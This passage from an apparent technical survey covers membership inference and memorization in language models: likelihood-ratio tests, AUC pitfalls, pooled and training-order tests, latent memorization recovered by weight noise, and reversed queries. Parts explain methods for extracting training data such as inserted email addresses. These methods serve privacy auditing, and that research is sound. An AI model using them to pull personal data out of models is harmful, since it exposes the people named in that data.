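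4. Fit a normal curve to each distribution, with means μ_in and μ_out and standard deviations σ_in and σ_out.
5. Compute the target model's loss on x, written ℓ, and divide the height of the "in" curve at ℓ by the height of the "out" curve:

Λ(x) = N(ℓ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(ℓ; μ_out, σ_out²)

6. Claim that x was in the training data if Λ(x) is above a threshold, chosen to keep false positives rare.

Suppose reference models trained without the letter above have an average loss of 2.97 on it, those trained with it average 2.86, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.04. If the target model's loss is 2.86, the ratio is about 44, which is strong evidence for membership even though the loss looked ordinary. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the same loss would give a ratio of only 1.2. The result therefore depends on how much the loss varies between training runs, as well as on how much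 training on the letter lowers it.

Carlini and colleagues compared the two methods on a small GPT-2 model they trained for 20 passes over half a million Wikipedia sentences. With equal numbers of training and unseen sentences, a loss threshold was right 50.0% of the time, the same as chance, while LiRA was right 65.6% of the time.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that thresholding a likelihood ratio detects the most members at any fixed false-positive rate. The lemma would apply in full if the tester could compare the probabilities of the entire target model under the two hypotheses, that x was in the training data and that it was not. LiRA compares the probabilities of a single number, the model's loss on x, so a test that uses more information may do better. LiRA corrects for how difficult x is to predict, but the loss is an average over tokens and doesn't show which ones the model predicted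 well.

Some later methods recover part of that information. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports that using the correlations between token losses significantly improves existing attacks. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) finds that memorization in fine-tuned models shows most clearly at positions where the model's top guess is wrong. When the guess is right, the model before fine-tuning was usually confident too, so those tokens add mostly noise.

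### What the AUC measures

Researchers usually summarize a membership test by its *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of members the test correctly flags against the share of non-members it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

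A test can reliably identify some members even when its AUC is near 0.5. For example, a test that identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses about everything else has an AUC of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, which few experiments could distinguish from 0.5. Carlini and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should report how many members a test detects at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. By that measure, LiRA detected only 1.4% of the members in the GPT-2 experiment.

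### The strong attack at larger scale

LiRA needs many reference models, so most research on large language models used attacks that take less compute. These did little better than guessing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether those attacks did poorly because they were too weak or because there was nothing to find. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on web text. The largest models each processed 20.4 billion tokens.

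In the most realistic experiments, each model was trained on its data once, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the attack used 128 reference models. Across model sizes, the AUC ranged from 0.547 for a model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for one with 85 million. It was 0.553 for the billion-parameter model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to attack.

The result also depended on how the attack was carried out. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC was 0.594 with four reference models and 0.678 with 64. Replacing the loss with the model's raw output scores, the *logits*, reduced the AUC from 0.678 to 0.576. A tester who used only four reference models, or who used logits instead of the loss, would have underestimated how much the model retained from the same training.

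Repeated training made the attack much stronger. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 500,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.944 after three, and approached 1 after 13. The attack can therefore separate members from non-members almost perfectly when training leaves strong traces. The modest scores after a single pass suggest that one exposure usually leaves a weak trace, at least in the average loss.

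Hayes and colleagues found that texts identified by membership inference were still hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. The researchers also tested these texts with probabilistic extraction, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. Even the most extractable member would have required about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating its suffix, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt. LiRA can detect a small improvement in the model's predictions spread over a long text, while verbatim extraction requires the model to generate every token in the suffix correctly.

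Other factors that affect extraction had mixed effects on membership inference. Longer texts were often easier to detect, as they are to extract, and so were texts from late in training. But removing duplicates from the training data, which usually reduces extraction, barely changed the AUC (0.683 before and 0.680 after). That comparison is weak because the procedure removed only about 4% of the texts.

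### Why chance-level results proved little

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that existing attacks barely beat random guessing on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They attributed this partly to models seeing large datasets only a few times, and partly to overlap between training texts and supposedly unseen ones. Both explanations are plausible, and neither implies that the models retained nothing.

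Many attacks seemed to work because the benchmarks were bad. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles written since the start of 2023 as non-members. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to any language model, could tell the old articles from the new ones well enough to catch 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, according to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

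Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test using models whose developers had published the order of the training texts. They took a version of the model saved partway through training and compared texts it had already seen with texts that came later in the same shuffled sequence. Word-based classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. Six published attacks also failed on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513, none significantly above 0.5.

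Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested whether these results mean that a single exposure leaves no trace by running weak and strong tests on the same documents and the same model. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. They paired documents of similar type, length and difficulty, then tossed a coin to decide which one to insert and which to hold out. The developer's original model, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replaced tokens, served as a nearly perfect reference model.

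For 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, the results were:

| Score used to rank documents | AUC |
|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.519 |
| Best score without a reference model | 0.566 |
| Loss compared with the model before this stage | 0.603 |
| Loss compared with a run on the original data in another order | 0.745 |
| Loss compared with the original run | 0.767 |

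Each row applies a different test to the same effects of training. On average, inserting a document lowered its loss by 0.022 nats per token relative to its partner, about the same change that memorizing the account number would make to the per-token loss on a 1,000-token letter. The inserted document's loss fell more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs. A tester who looked only at the loss would have detected almost none of this effect.

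Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on the accuracy of weaker attacks. That may hold for attacks that use the same information against the same models, but the bound does not apply to language models generally, since Banaei and colleagues reached 0.767 after one exposure in a billion-parameter model. The conditions in that test were favourable, because the reference was unusually close and each document began exactly where the model's context window began.

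Tests of a model's internal activations might detect still more stored content, but the evidence so far is shaky. In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on activations and attention patterns. They report an average AUC of 0.85 on popular benchmarks, including several datasets where loss-based scores were near 0.5. The benchmarks include WikiMIA and MIMIR, and Wang and colleagues note that a word-based classifier can separate members from non-members in some versions of MIMIR with an AUC of up to 0.86. A classifier trained on activations could pick up the same differences between the texts, so the high scores do not yet show that the model stored the texts.

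### Pooling weak signals

A signal too weak to identify one text can become clear when averaged over many. If membership shifts each text's score by d standard deviations, it shifts the average over n independent texts by d√n standard deviations of that average. In the OLMo experiment, d was 0.71 for the difference within a pair, so 13 pairs shift the average by about 2.6 standard deviations. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the usual 5% significance level. When the reference is the model before the final stage, which is a weaker reference, the same test requires 87 pairs.

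Pooling reduces random noise but not systematic bias. Banaei and colleagues found that arXiv papers they had never inserted also became easier to predict, by 0.042 nats per token, because the model had trained on many other arXiv papers. Insertion itself added only 0.023 nats for papers of this kind. A publisher who pooled a thousand articles without comparing them with similar unseen ones could get overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on something similar, and mistake it for evidence that the model had trained on those articles.

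Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, avoid the need for unseen texts by using the order of the training data. A palimpsest is a manuscript that has been written over but still shows faint traces of its erased text. Similarly, later training partly overwrites the effect of each text on a model, so the model tends to predict recently seen texts slightly better than earlier ones. Their test is meant to show whether one model derives from another, for example when a company suspects that a competitor has adapted its model without permission.

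The tester samples training sequences, records when each one appeared, and computes its log-probability under the suspect model. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation ρ, which measures how closely the ranking by probability matches the ranking by time. If the developer shuffled the data at random, a text's difficulty, style and subject have no systematic relation to its position. For a model unrelated to that training run, any correlation must therefore be due to chance, and

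t = ρ × √[(n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)]

follows a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives a *p-value*, the probability of a correlation at least that large by chance.

A correlation of 0.01 over 100 sequences gives t ≈ 0.1 and a p-value of about 0.46, which is no evidence. Over a million sequences, the same correlation gives t ≈ 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, using up to a million 64-token sequences. Subtracting the log-probabilities of an independent reference model removed much of the variation in difficulty and cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

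They tested more than 40 models that other developers had adapted from Pythia and OLMo, and obtained p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The order of an OLMo model's first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens (p < 10⁻¹⁰), and in a later version after another 2.3 trillion (p < 10⁻⁴). One widely used Pythia model also appears to be mislabelled. It is documented as trained on deduplicated data, but it matched the order of the original data instead, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

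These models belong to the family on which Wang and colleagues found individual attacks no better than chance. An earlier study of Pythia had found that memorized sequences were spread evenly through training, which seemed to rule out an effect of training order, but it counted only exact matches. Potts (2026), one of Kuditipudi's co-authors, suggests in the commentary *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* that this strict criterion hid the effect.

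### Why a pooled test cannot settle the case of one document

A significant correlation with training order shows that the model's weights hold information about the training run as a whole. At least some of the texts must have left a trace, but the result does not show which ones. A correlation of 0.01 accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in the rankings, and it could come from tiny traces of nearly every text or from stronger traces of a few. The test also cannot be applied to a single document, because a correlation requires more than one.

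The absence of a correlation also does not show that the model has forgotten the documents in the sample. The test detects differences between early and late texts, so a model that retained every text equally well would show no correlation. A hundred thoroughly memorized letters would also barely affect a ranking of a million sequences.

In the OLMo experiment, thirteen pairs were usually enough to detect training on a collection. But for individual documents, even with the best reference model, the test detected only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If a tester starts with even odds that a document was in the training data, a negative result lowers the probability only from 50% to 49.3%. Some of the missed documents may have left no trace, but the test cannot show which ones.

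Better calibration helps with some kinds of text. Banaei and colleagues had set a single threshold for all documents, which the high scores of unseen arXiv papers pushed up. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test caught 52% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. A miss is therefore some evidence of absence for a short forum post, but very little for a long paper.

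## Tracking the same sequences through training

Most of the tests described so far examine a model at one moment. The developers of a few open models publish the order of their training data and a series of *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. A tester can pick a text that the model saw at a known step and run the same test on every later checkpoint. If the model stops reproducing the text, then starts again without having seen it or anything like it in between, the weights must have held the text during the gap. This is unusually direct evidence that the tests run during the gap missed stored text.

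### Forgetting curves

Earlier work measured how fast models forget on average. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues took a partly trained model, trained it once on a batch of held-out Wikipedia text, and then resumed normal training. At intervals they measured the share of the batch's tokens that matched the model's top prediction. In a 2.7-billion-parameter model, this share fell quickly at first and then levelled off well above zero. They named the lowest value the *forgetting baseline* and found that it was higher in larger models. It hardly depended on when the batch was introduced, but training on the batch several times in a row raised it by roughly a percentage point.

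A model predicts many tokens correctly even in text it has never seen, and larger models predict more of them. The baseline is not adjusted for this, so part of its height, and part of its rise with model size, may reflect general skill rather than permanent memory. The effect of repetition is better evidence of retention, because the text stays the same and only the number of exposures changes. Tirumala and colleagues also found that the model's loss on the batch could keep rising after accuracy had levelled off, which means the model was still assigning the text lower probability. And because the curve averages over a whole batch, it would look smooth even if the model lost individual passages and later recovered them.

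### Scores that fluctuate without falling

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, followed individual passages instead. (Sunny Duan, the lead author, is not the Michael Duan who led the membership study discussed earlier.) They tested Pythia 1B every 3,000 training steps from step 10,000 to step 43,000, and also used a second open model, Amber-7B.

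They wanted passages that resembled private records, which are distinctive and rare, so they kept only those that appeared once in the training data and that a standard compression program could not shrink below 80% of their original length. They gave the model 32 tokens of context, generated 64 tokens by greedy decoding, and counted the edits needed to turn the output into the true continuation. A perfect copy needs 0 edits, and unrelated text needs close to 64.

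The scores rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, but their average showed no trend and their spread did not grow. Passages became easier to reproduce about as often as they became harder, and the model again produced some that it had stopped producing. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the scores followed a random walk, in which changes accumulate and the scores drift further apart over time (p < 10⁻⁸). Duan and colleagues take this to mean that a memorized passage sits at a stable point, to which the model tends to return as training changes the weights.

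The pooled scores are weak support for that idea. An edit distance over 64 tokens is bounded, so its spread would have to stop growing anyway. The great majority of the passages also had high distances at the first two checkpoints. If a model has stored nothing about a passage, its output will differ from the true text in slightly different ways at each checkpoint, and the distance will fluctuate around a high value with no trend. The stronger evidence of storage comes from the few passages that reach a low distance, since a model is very unlikely to get more than 50 of 64 distinctive tokens right by luck.

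The lack of a downward trend doesn't contradict the forgetting curves either. The passages came from early in training and the first measurement was at step 10,000, so the steep initial decline could already have ended for many of them.

Some of the fluctuation may not involve forgetting. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, started from an existing list of sequences that Pythia models reproduce word for word. When they ran the same test on the same models, between 10% and 20% of their sample failed. They attribute the failures to small numerical differences between their hardware and software and those used for the original list. If rounding errors can change the result, a slight change in the weights can too. Counting edits only partly solves the problem, because one wrong token can still cause the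 rest of the greedy output to diverge.

### Recovering passages with random noise

If a passage is still in the weights and only their exact state at one checkpoint hides it, some other small change might bring it out. Duan and colleagues tested this on passages whose distance was above 50 at step 10,000 but fell below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. For each passage they:

1. took the weights from step 10,000;
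2. added a small random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with a magnitude of 2 × 10⁻³;
3. gave the altered model the same 32 tokens and measured the edit distance of its output;
4. repeated this with 200 different draws of noise and kept the lowest distance.

With noise, the step-10,000 model did about as well on these passages as the step-19,000 model. Adding noise to the step-19,000 model made little difference. The researchers ran the same procedure on passages that the model had seen but never reproduced during the period, and on passages that it had not yet reached in training. Noise did not recover passages from either group. They used the term *latent memorization* for retention that a standard test misses at one moment but that appears later or after a small change to the model.

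The noise contains no information about the passage. The tester uses the true text to pick the best of the 200 outputs, but that choice adds at most log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A 64-token passage contains about 277 bits if a model that has never seen it has a loss of 3 nats per token. Nearly all the information in a successful output must therefore have come from the step-10,000 weights, whether as a memory of that passage or as knowledge of similar text.

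Duan and colleagues also tried to recover the passages by ordinary sampling, drawing 200 continuations at each of four *temperatures*, settings that control how often sampling departs from the most likely tokens. No temperature reliably recovered the passages. But the loss on the latent passages was much lower than on either of the other groups, so a tester could have identified them by looking at the loss.

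These two results are compatible. To have an even chance of seeing an exact 64-token continuation in 200 samples, the model must give it a probability of about 0.35%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.09 nats per token. A passage with a loss of 0.5 nats per token would be unusually predictable for distinctive text, yet its probability would be about 10⁻¹⁴, and both greedy decoding and sampling would miss it.

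### What the noise experiment leaves open

The experiment shows that noise can bring out text that later training would also have brought out. It does not show how common such text is, because it used passages already known to reappear. Suppose a model stops reproducing 1,000 passages, 50 of them later return, and noise recovers all 50. The other 950 might be gone, or they might still be stored but need a different kind of probe. The selection rule also did not require the model to have reproduced a passage before step 10,000, so some of the passages in the experiment may have been appearing for the first time.

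Keeping the best of 200 attempts would improve the score of any text. The two comparison groups help control for this, because their passages had the same 200 attempts and were not recovered. But both groups had much higher losses than the latent passages. A better comparison would use unseen passages with equally low losses, because noise might help a model complete a predictable notice whether or not it had stored that notice.

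Near-duplicates are a more serious worry. The training data had been deduplicated, and in a further analysis the researchers dropped every passage that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training text. Shorter stock phrases can still pass this filter. One of the published examples is a blog disclaimer telling readers to check product claims with the manufacturer. Its main sentence is about 26 tokens long and reads like wording that many blogs share. Another example is an automatic notice in Spanish from a support channel for the Ubuntu operating system. At later checkpoints the model produced a different version, which included an instruction to type a "join" command that is not in the original. It had presumably learned that version from other chat logs.

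Near-duplicates that the model saw after step 10,000 could explain why it could reproduce a passage again later in training, but not why adding noise to the step-10,000 weights recovered the passage. Near-duplicates seen before step 10,000 could explain that recovery. In that case, the weights would still hold the text, but the claim that a single exposure was enough would fail.

The evidence is also limited. The noise results come from two checkpoints of one model. The longer series of Pythia measurements ends at step 43,000, about 30% of the way through training, so it can't show whether early passages were still latent in the finished model.

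Adding noise would make a poor general-purpose test. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that memorized sequences are more sensitive to noise than other text. Noise disrupts the model's early layers, and the later layers correct less of the disruption when the sequence is memorized. Noise is therefore more likely to damage recall than to improve it, and identifying the rare cases where it helps requires a copy of the text.

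The workshop paper *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) reports that more training text can often be extracted from a model made by averaging the weights of several others than from any one of them. One possible explanation is that each model holds the same text along with its own random disturbance, and averaging cancels some of the disturbance. Another is that the averaged model combines different texts that the original models had each stored.

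### Email addresses that come back

Ordinary training can also bring out text that an earlier test missed. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text after inserting email addresses from the Enron corpus, each exactly once. After every tenth of the training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from unrelated web pages and searched its output for the inserted addresses. The same prompts had produced none of them before fine-tuning.

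The model produced some addresses soon after training on them and then stopped, though some of those reappeared at later checkpoints. It produced others for the first time only after it had moved on to different text, which the researchers call *assisted memorization*. Later in training, the mean rate of assisted memorization was 0.03, compared with 0.01 for immediate memorization. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B showed the same pattern, while smaller versions of GPT-2 showed less of it.

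Borkar and colleagues tested whether these addresses would eventually have become extractable whatever the model trained on. They took four of the addresses and replaced the intervening training data with fresh data, seven times for each address. The address became extractable in only about 36% of the trials. They then looked for what the data in the successful trials had in common, and suspected text that overlapped with the address, such as another address with the same first name. When they removed text containing the relevant names and repeated that stretch of training, only 10 of 177 late-appearing addresses became extractable.

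That is a large effect, but the model might have failed to produce some of those addresses after any change to the data. In the trials with fresh data, 64% failed. At that rate, about 113 of the 177 addresses would have failed here, compared with the 167 that did. The right baseline is probably lower than 64%, because the fresh-data trials replaced everything, while the removal left most of the text in place. A run that removed the same amount of unrelated text would show how much of the effect is due to the names.

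A second analysis does point to overlap. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish late-appearing addresses from others with the same first name that stayed hidden. Of the addresses it predicted would appear, 94% did, and it identified 87% of those that appeared. By far the most useful feature was the number of two-token fragments an address shared with the text from the latest stretch of training.

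Overlap could also help a model produce an address it has not stored. Many work addresses consist of a first name, a surname and a company domain, so a model that has just seen the right names could put an address together from them. The fine-tuned models sometimes output addresses that were not in their training data. Matched controls, such as Enron addresses withheld from training, would show how often models construct addresses this way.

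### Random noise or related text

Duan and colleagues suggest that further training acts like random noise on a stored passage. The weights as a whole moved somewhat like a random walk. The distance between Pythia checkpoints was 0.0044 after 1,000 steps and 0.012 after 9,000, about 2.7 times as large. A random walk would have tripled the distance, and steady movement in one direction would have increased it ninefold.

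However, removing particular names from the data seems to have had a large effect for email addresses. If training acted only as noise, it would not matter which texts came next, and removing those names would have no special effect. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) likewise find that what a model memorizes over several passes through its data depends on patterns in the data, and that recent exposure alone does not explain it.

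Related text may also have caused some of the returns in Pythia. The filter against near-duplicates removed only runs of 30 tokens or more, while the best predictor in the email study was overlap of just two tokens. But the noise experiment involved no further training text, so overlap can't be necessary in every case. Perhaps the model is already close to outputting a latent text, and any change in the right direction is enough. Random changes would sometimes go in that direction, and changes from related text would do so more often. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and they differ in many other ways, including that the Pythia study followed 64-token passages through pretraining while the email study followed short addresses through fine-tuning.

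Training on later data can make a model reproduce text from earlier training data, so Borkar and colleagues recommend that audits cover the data from every stage of training, not just the latest.

### When later training overwrites a text

Some texts that tests stop detecting are no longer stored in the model. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with a billion parameters. They chose at random which texts to insert and how often, up to 256 times each, and removed matching documents from the rest of the data. When all the insertions fell in the first quarter of a 100-billion-token training run, their tests found no memorization in the final model. Memorization scores at intermediate checkpoints fell once the insertions stopped. When all the insertions fell in the last quarter, the final model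 memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run.

Wei and colleagues' tests included the loss, the measure that had identified the latent passages in Pythia. If a large share of the early texts had been latent in the same way, their average loss should have stayed below that of similar texts outside the training data. The average could still hide a handful of latent passages, and Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds. Together, the two studies most likely mean that models forget most early text but retain a small minority of it.

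In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models to memorize random strings of letters, one after another, so that near-duplicates could not interfere. The models forgot older strings as they learned new ones, although they forgot less as the number of strings grew. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) derives a similar effect mathematically for a simplified model in which training changes only one matrix. In this model, each training step on other text lowers the score for the memorized token by at least some minimum amount. *Position* (2026), which reviews research on training dynamics, also describes models as progressively forgetting earlier data unless training returns to it.

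These results show that recall gets worse, but they don't show why. Eichin and colleagues tried to trace the cause by splitting each change in a model's loss on a passage into contributions from the different parts of a training step. If θₛ are the weights at step s, x is the passage and ℓ is the loss, then

ℓ(θₛ₊₁; x) − ℓ(θₛ; x) = −Σ ‖Φ‖ × ‖uᵢ‖ × cos(Φ, uᵢ)

Each uᵢ is one part of the update that training subtracts from the weights. Some parts come from individual training texts, one from the momentum of earlier steps, and one from *weight decay*, a rule that slightly shrinks the weights at every step. Φ is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the step, and points in the direction that would increase the loss fastest. A positive cosine means that part of the update improves the model's prediction of x, while a negative cosine means it makes the prediction worse, as interference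 from other text would.

They applied this to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared memorized sequences that appeared more than five times in the training data with those that appeared five times or fewer, and included controls of both kinds that the final model did not reproduce. In Pythia 1B, the updates from memorized sequences moved the model more directly toward learning those sequences than the updates from controls did. The cosine between a sequence's gradient and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized sequences, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for controls.

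The effect of other training data differed more sharply between frequent and rare sequences. For the frequent sequences, the cosine with other training data turned negative around step 256 and kept falling until the end of training, so other text was undoing what the model had learned about them. Weight decay also worked against them, and both effects were strongest in the model's lower layers. For the rare sequences, the cosine stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that frequent sequences need repetition to repair the damage, while rare ones are stored in a way that other updates barely affect.

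This could explain why the studies of forgetting seem to disagree. The passages that persisted in Pythia had appeared only once, so they count as rare sequences. Many of the inserted texts in *Hubble* appeared dozens or hundreds of times, and once the repetition stopped, no further copies offset the damage from later training. If so, the decay in those models was at least partly real interference, and a better prompt would not necessarily recover the texts.

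The decomposition is limited to 32 sequences of each kind, and it simulates training updates at the saved checkpoints without momentum. The final model could reproduce all the memorized sequences, and no group consisted of sequences that a model had reproduced and then lost. The analysis therefore shows a pressure towards forgetting only in texts that the final model could still reproduce. A rise in the loss, like any other failed test, also doesn't prove that the information is gone.

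Other text and weight decay damaged the memorized sequences less in larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay slightly favoured those sequences on average. This fits Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models have higher forgetting baselines. Much of the evidence for real forgetting comes from models with about a billion parameters, so it may overstate how much larger models forget.

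## Reversed, contextual and two-sided queries

A tester can also leave the model unchanged and ask it a different question to find content that an earlier test missed. This needs no checkpoints, added noise or further training, but a more helpful question may reveal part of the answer.

### Facts that come out in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. To rule out earlier exposure, they invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 others that put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the order. They then asked about the facts in both directions and counted exact matches:

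| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because it is harder to match a long description exactly than a name.

For facts presented with the name first, Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 the description and detected no difference between the probability of the correct name and that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. In the extraction studies, generation probability often revealed text that greedy decoding had missed, but here it did not reveal the names, even though the same model could give the description from the name half the time. A careful tester who asked only "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" could reasonably have concluded that the model had never learned the fact.

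The effect also appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, with ten attempts per pair, it succeeded for only 33% of those pairs. The reversed question therefore had a sensitivity of 33% on facts that GPT-4 had just recalled. GPT-4 may have been trained to decline some questions about private individuals, but Llama 1 models without such training showed the same gap.

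The asymmetry arises because a sentence that begins with "Uriah Hawthorne" trains these models to predict the composition after the name, but not the name after the composition. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of a one-layer model, in which training on "A is B" strengthened the weight from A to B but not the one from B to A.

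A model can fail a reversed query even when it has learned how relations such as father and son fit together. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. Under good training conditions, a model that had read only "A is the father of B" could answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time, so it had learned the relation. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question gave B and asked for A. A diffusion language model, which does not generate text from left to right, did not show this drop.

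Changing the fine-tuning data can weaken the reversal curse in left-to-right models. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, did this with a one-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. An auditor who has no control over a model's training can still ask about each fact in both directions.

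### Working backwards from known text

Asking in the other direction requires the tester to have an answer in mind already. Bayes' rule turns this into a procedure. Let b be the known text and a a candidate for the missing part. Then

P(a | b) = P(a) × P(b | a) / Σ P(a′) × P(b | a′)

where the sum runs over all the candidates a′. The tester puts each candidate in front of the known text and measures how well the model predicts that text. This uses the association in the direction in which the model learned it. The result can differ greatly from the probability that the model gives to a when prompted with b, because nothing in training forces the two to agree.

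For example, Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a fact that *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses as an illustration. Suppose a model cannot name the band when asked who first played there. The tester lists Oasis and three other bands, treats all four as equally likely, and prompts the model with the start of a sentence about each band's first gig. The model gives "the Boardwalk" a probability of 0.02 after Oasis and 0.0005 after each of the others. Then

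P(Oasis | the Boardwalk) = 0.25 × 0.02 / (0.25 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.0005) = 0.02 / 0.0215 ≈ 93%

A tester who asked where Oasis first played might also have missed the fact, because a continuation with a probability of 2% is rarely the model's top choice. The tester would have to compare bands to detect it.

The 93% depends on the length of the list. With 40 other bands at 0.0005 each, it falls to 50%, and with 1,000 it falls to about 4%. Oasis ranks first in every case, and the Boardwalk remains 40 times as likely after Oasis as after any other band. The tester should therefore report the rank and the ratio as well. The other bands also need to be similar to Oasis, for the same reason that extraction tests need matched controls. If they were all Brazilian jazz groups, Oasis might rank first only because the club is in Manchester.

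The method can only score candidates that someone has listed. Listing them is manageable for bands or spouses but not for ordinary text. *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) considers the task of finding the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave" in the American national anthem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token lines, and the known line does little to narrow them down.

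They suggest using phrases that occur more than once in a text. The words "star-spangled banner" appear at several points in the anthem, so a model can start from a late line, reach the phrase, and continue with an earlier line. In a small experiment, they trained a two-layer model on number sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Given 264, the model produced 79 and then 155, which had come before 264 in training, with 100% accuracy. When the repeated number had n different continuations in training, accuracy fell to about 1 in n. A tester would still have a short list of candidates to score by Bayes' rule.

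A model trained from right to left could also supply candidates. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained such models with two and seven billion parameters and report that the models avoid the reversal curse. Because a backward model has its own weights, its guesses are not direct evidence of what another model has memorized. A tester could use them only as candidates for the model under test to score.

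In the simplest version, the tested model generates its own candidate answers. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, applied an existing method of this kind to Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning it on Enron emails. To recover a hidden email address, they had the model generate 16 candidates from the preceding text, added the following text to each, and kept the candidate that made the passage most predictable. This recovered 49.9% of the addresses, compared with 35.9% for greedy decoding from the preceding text alone. The following text helped even though the model could not use it while generating the candidates.

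### Stored facts that models fail to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues measured how often models store a fact but fail to answer questions about it. They built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each, and tested 13 models on it. They use two separate criteria:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the missing answer when given the article's text up to that point, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the text. Passing one of these two tasks is enough.
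- A model *knows* a fact if it can answer four questions without the article's text, two in the original direction and two reversed. It must pass all four.

Each question went to each model eight times, and the model passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without *thinking* (writing out intermediate text before the answer). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11–12%. A tester who relied on direct questions would have classified many stored facts as missing.

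Direct questions missed the largest share of encoded facts when those facts were obscure. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the popular group but only 63.3% in the obscure group. This matters for privacy audits, which are mostly about obscure facts.

Part of the overall gap comes from the definitions, since a model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tasks but knows it only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though the tasks were equally difficult. In practice, a model's results on the same fact are related, which makes this effect smaller. Comparing directions is fairer because both have the same number of questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9%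 of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, so a gap remains, but it is far smaller than GPT-3's.

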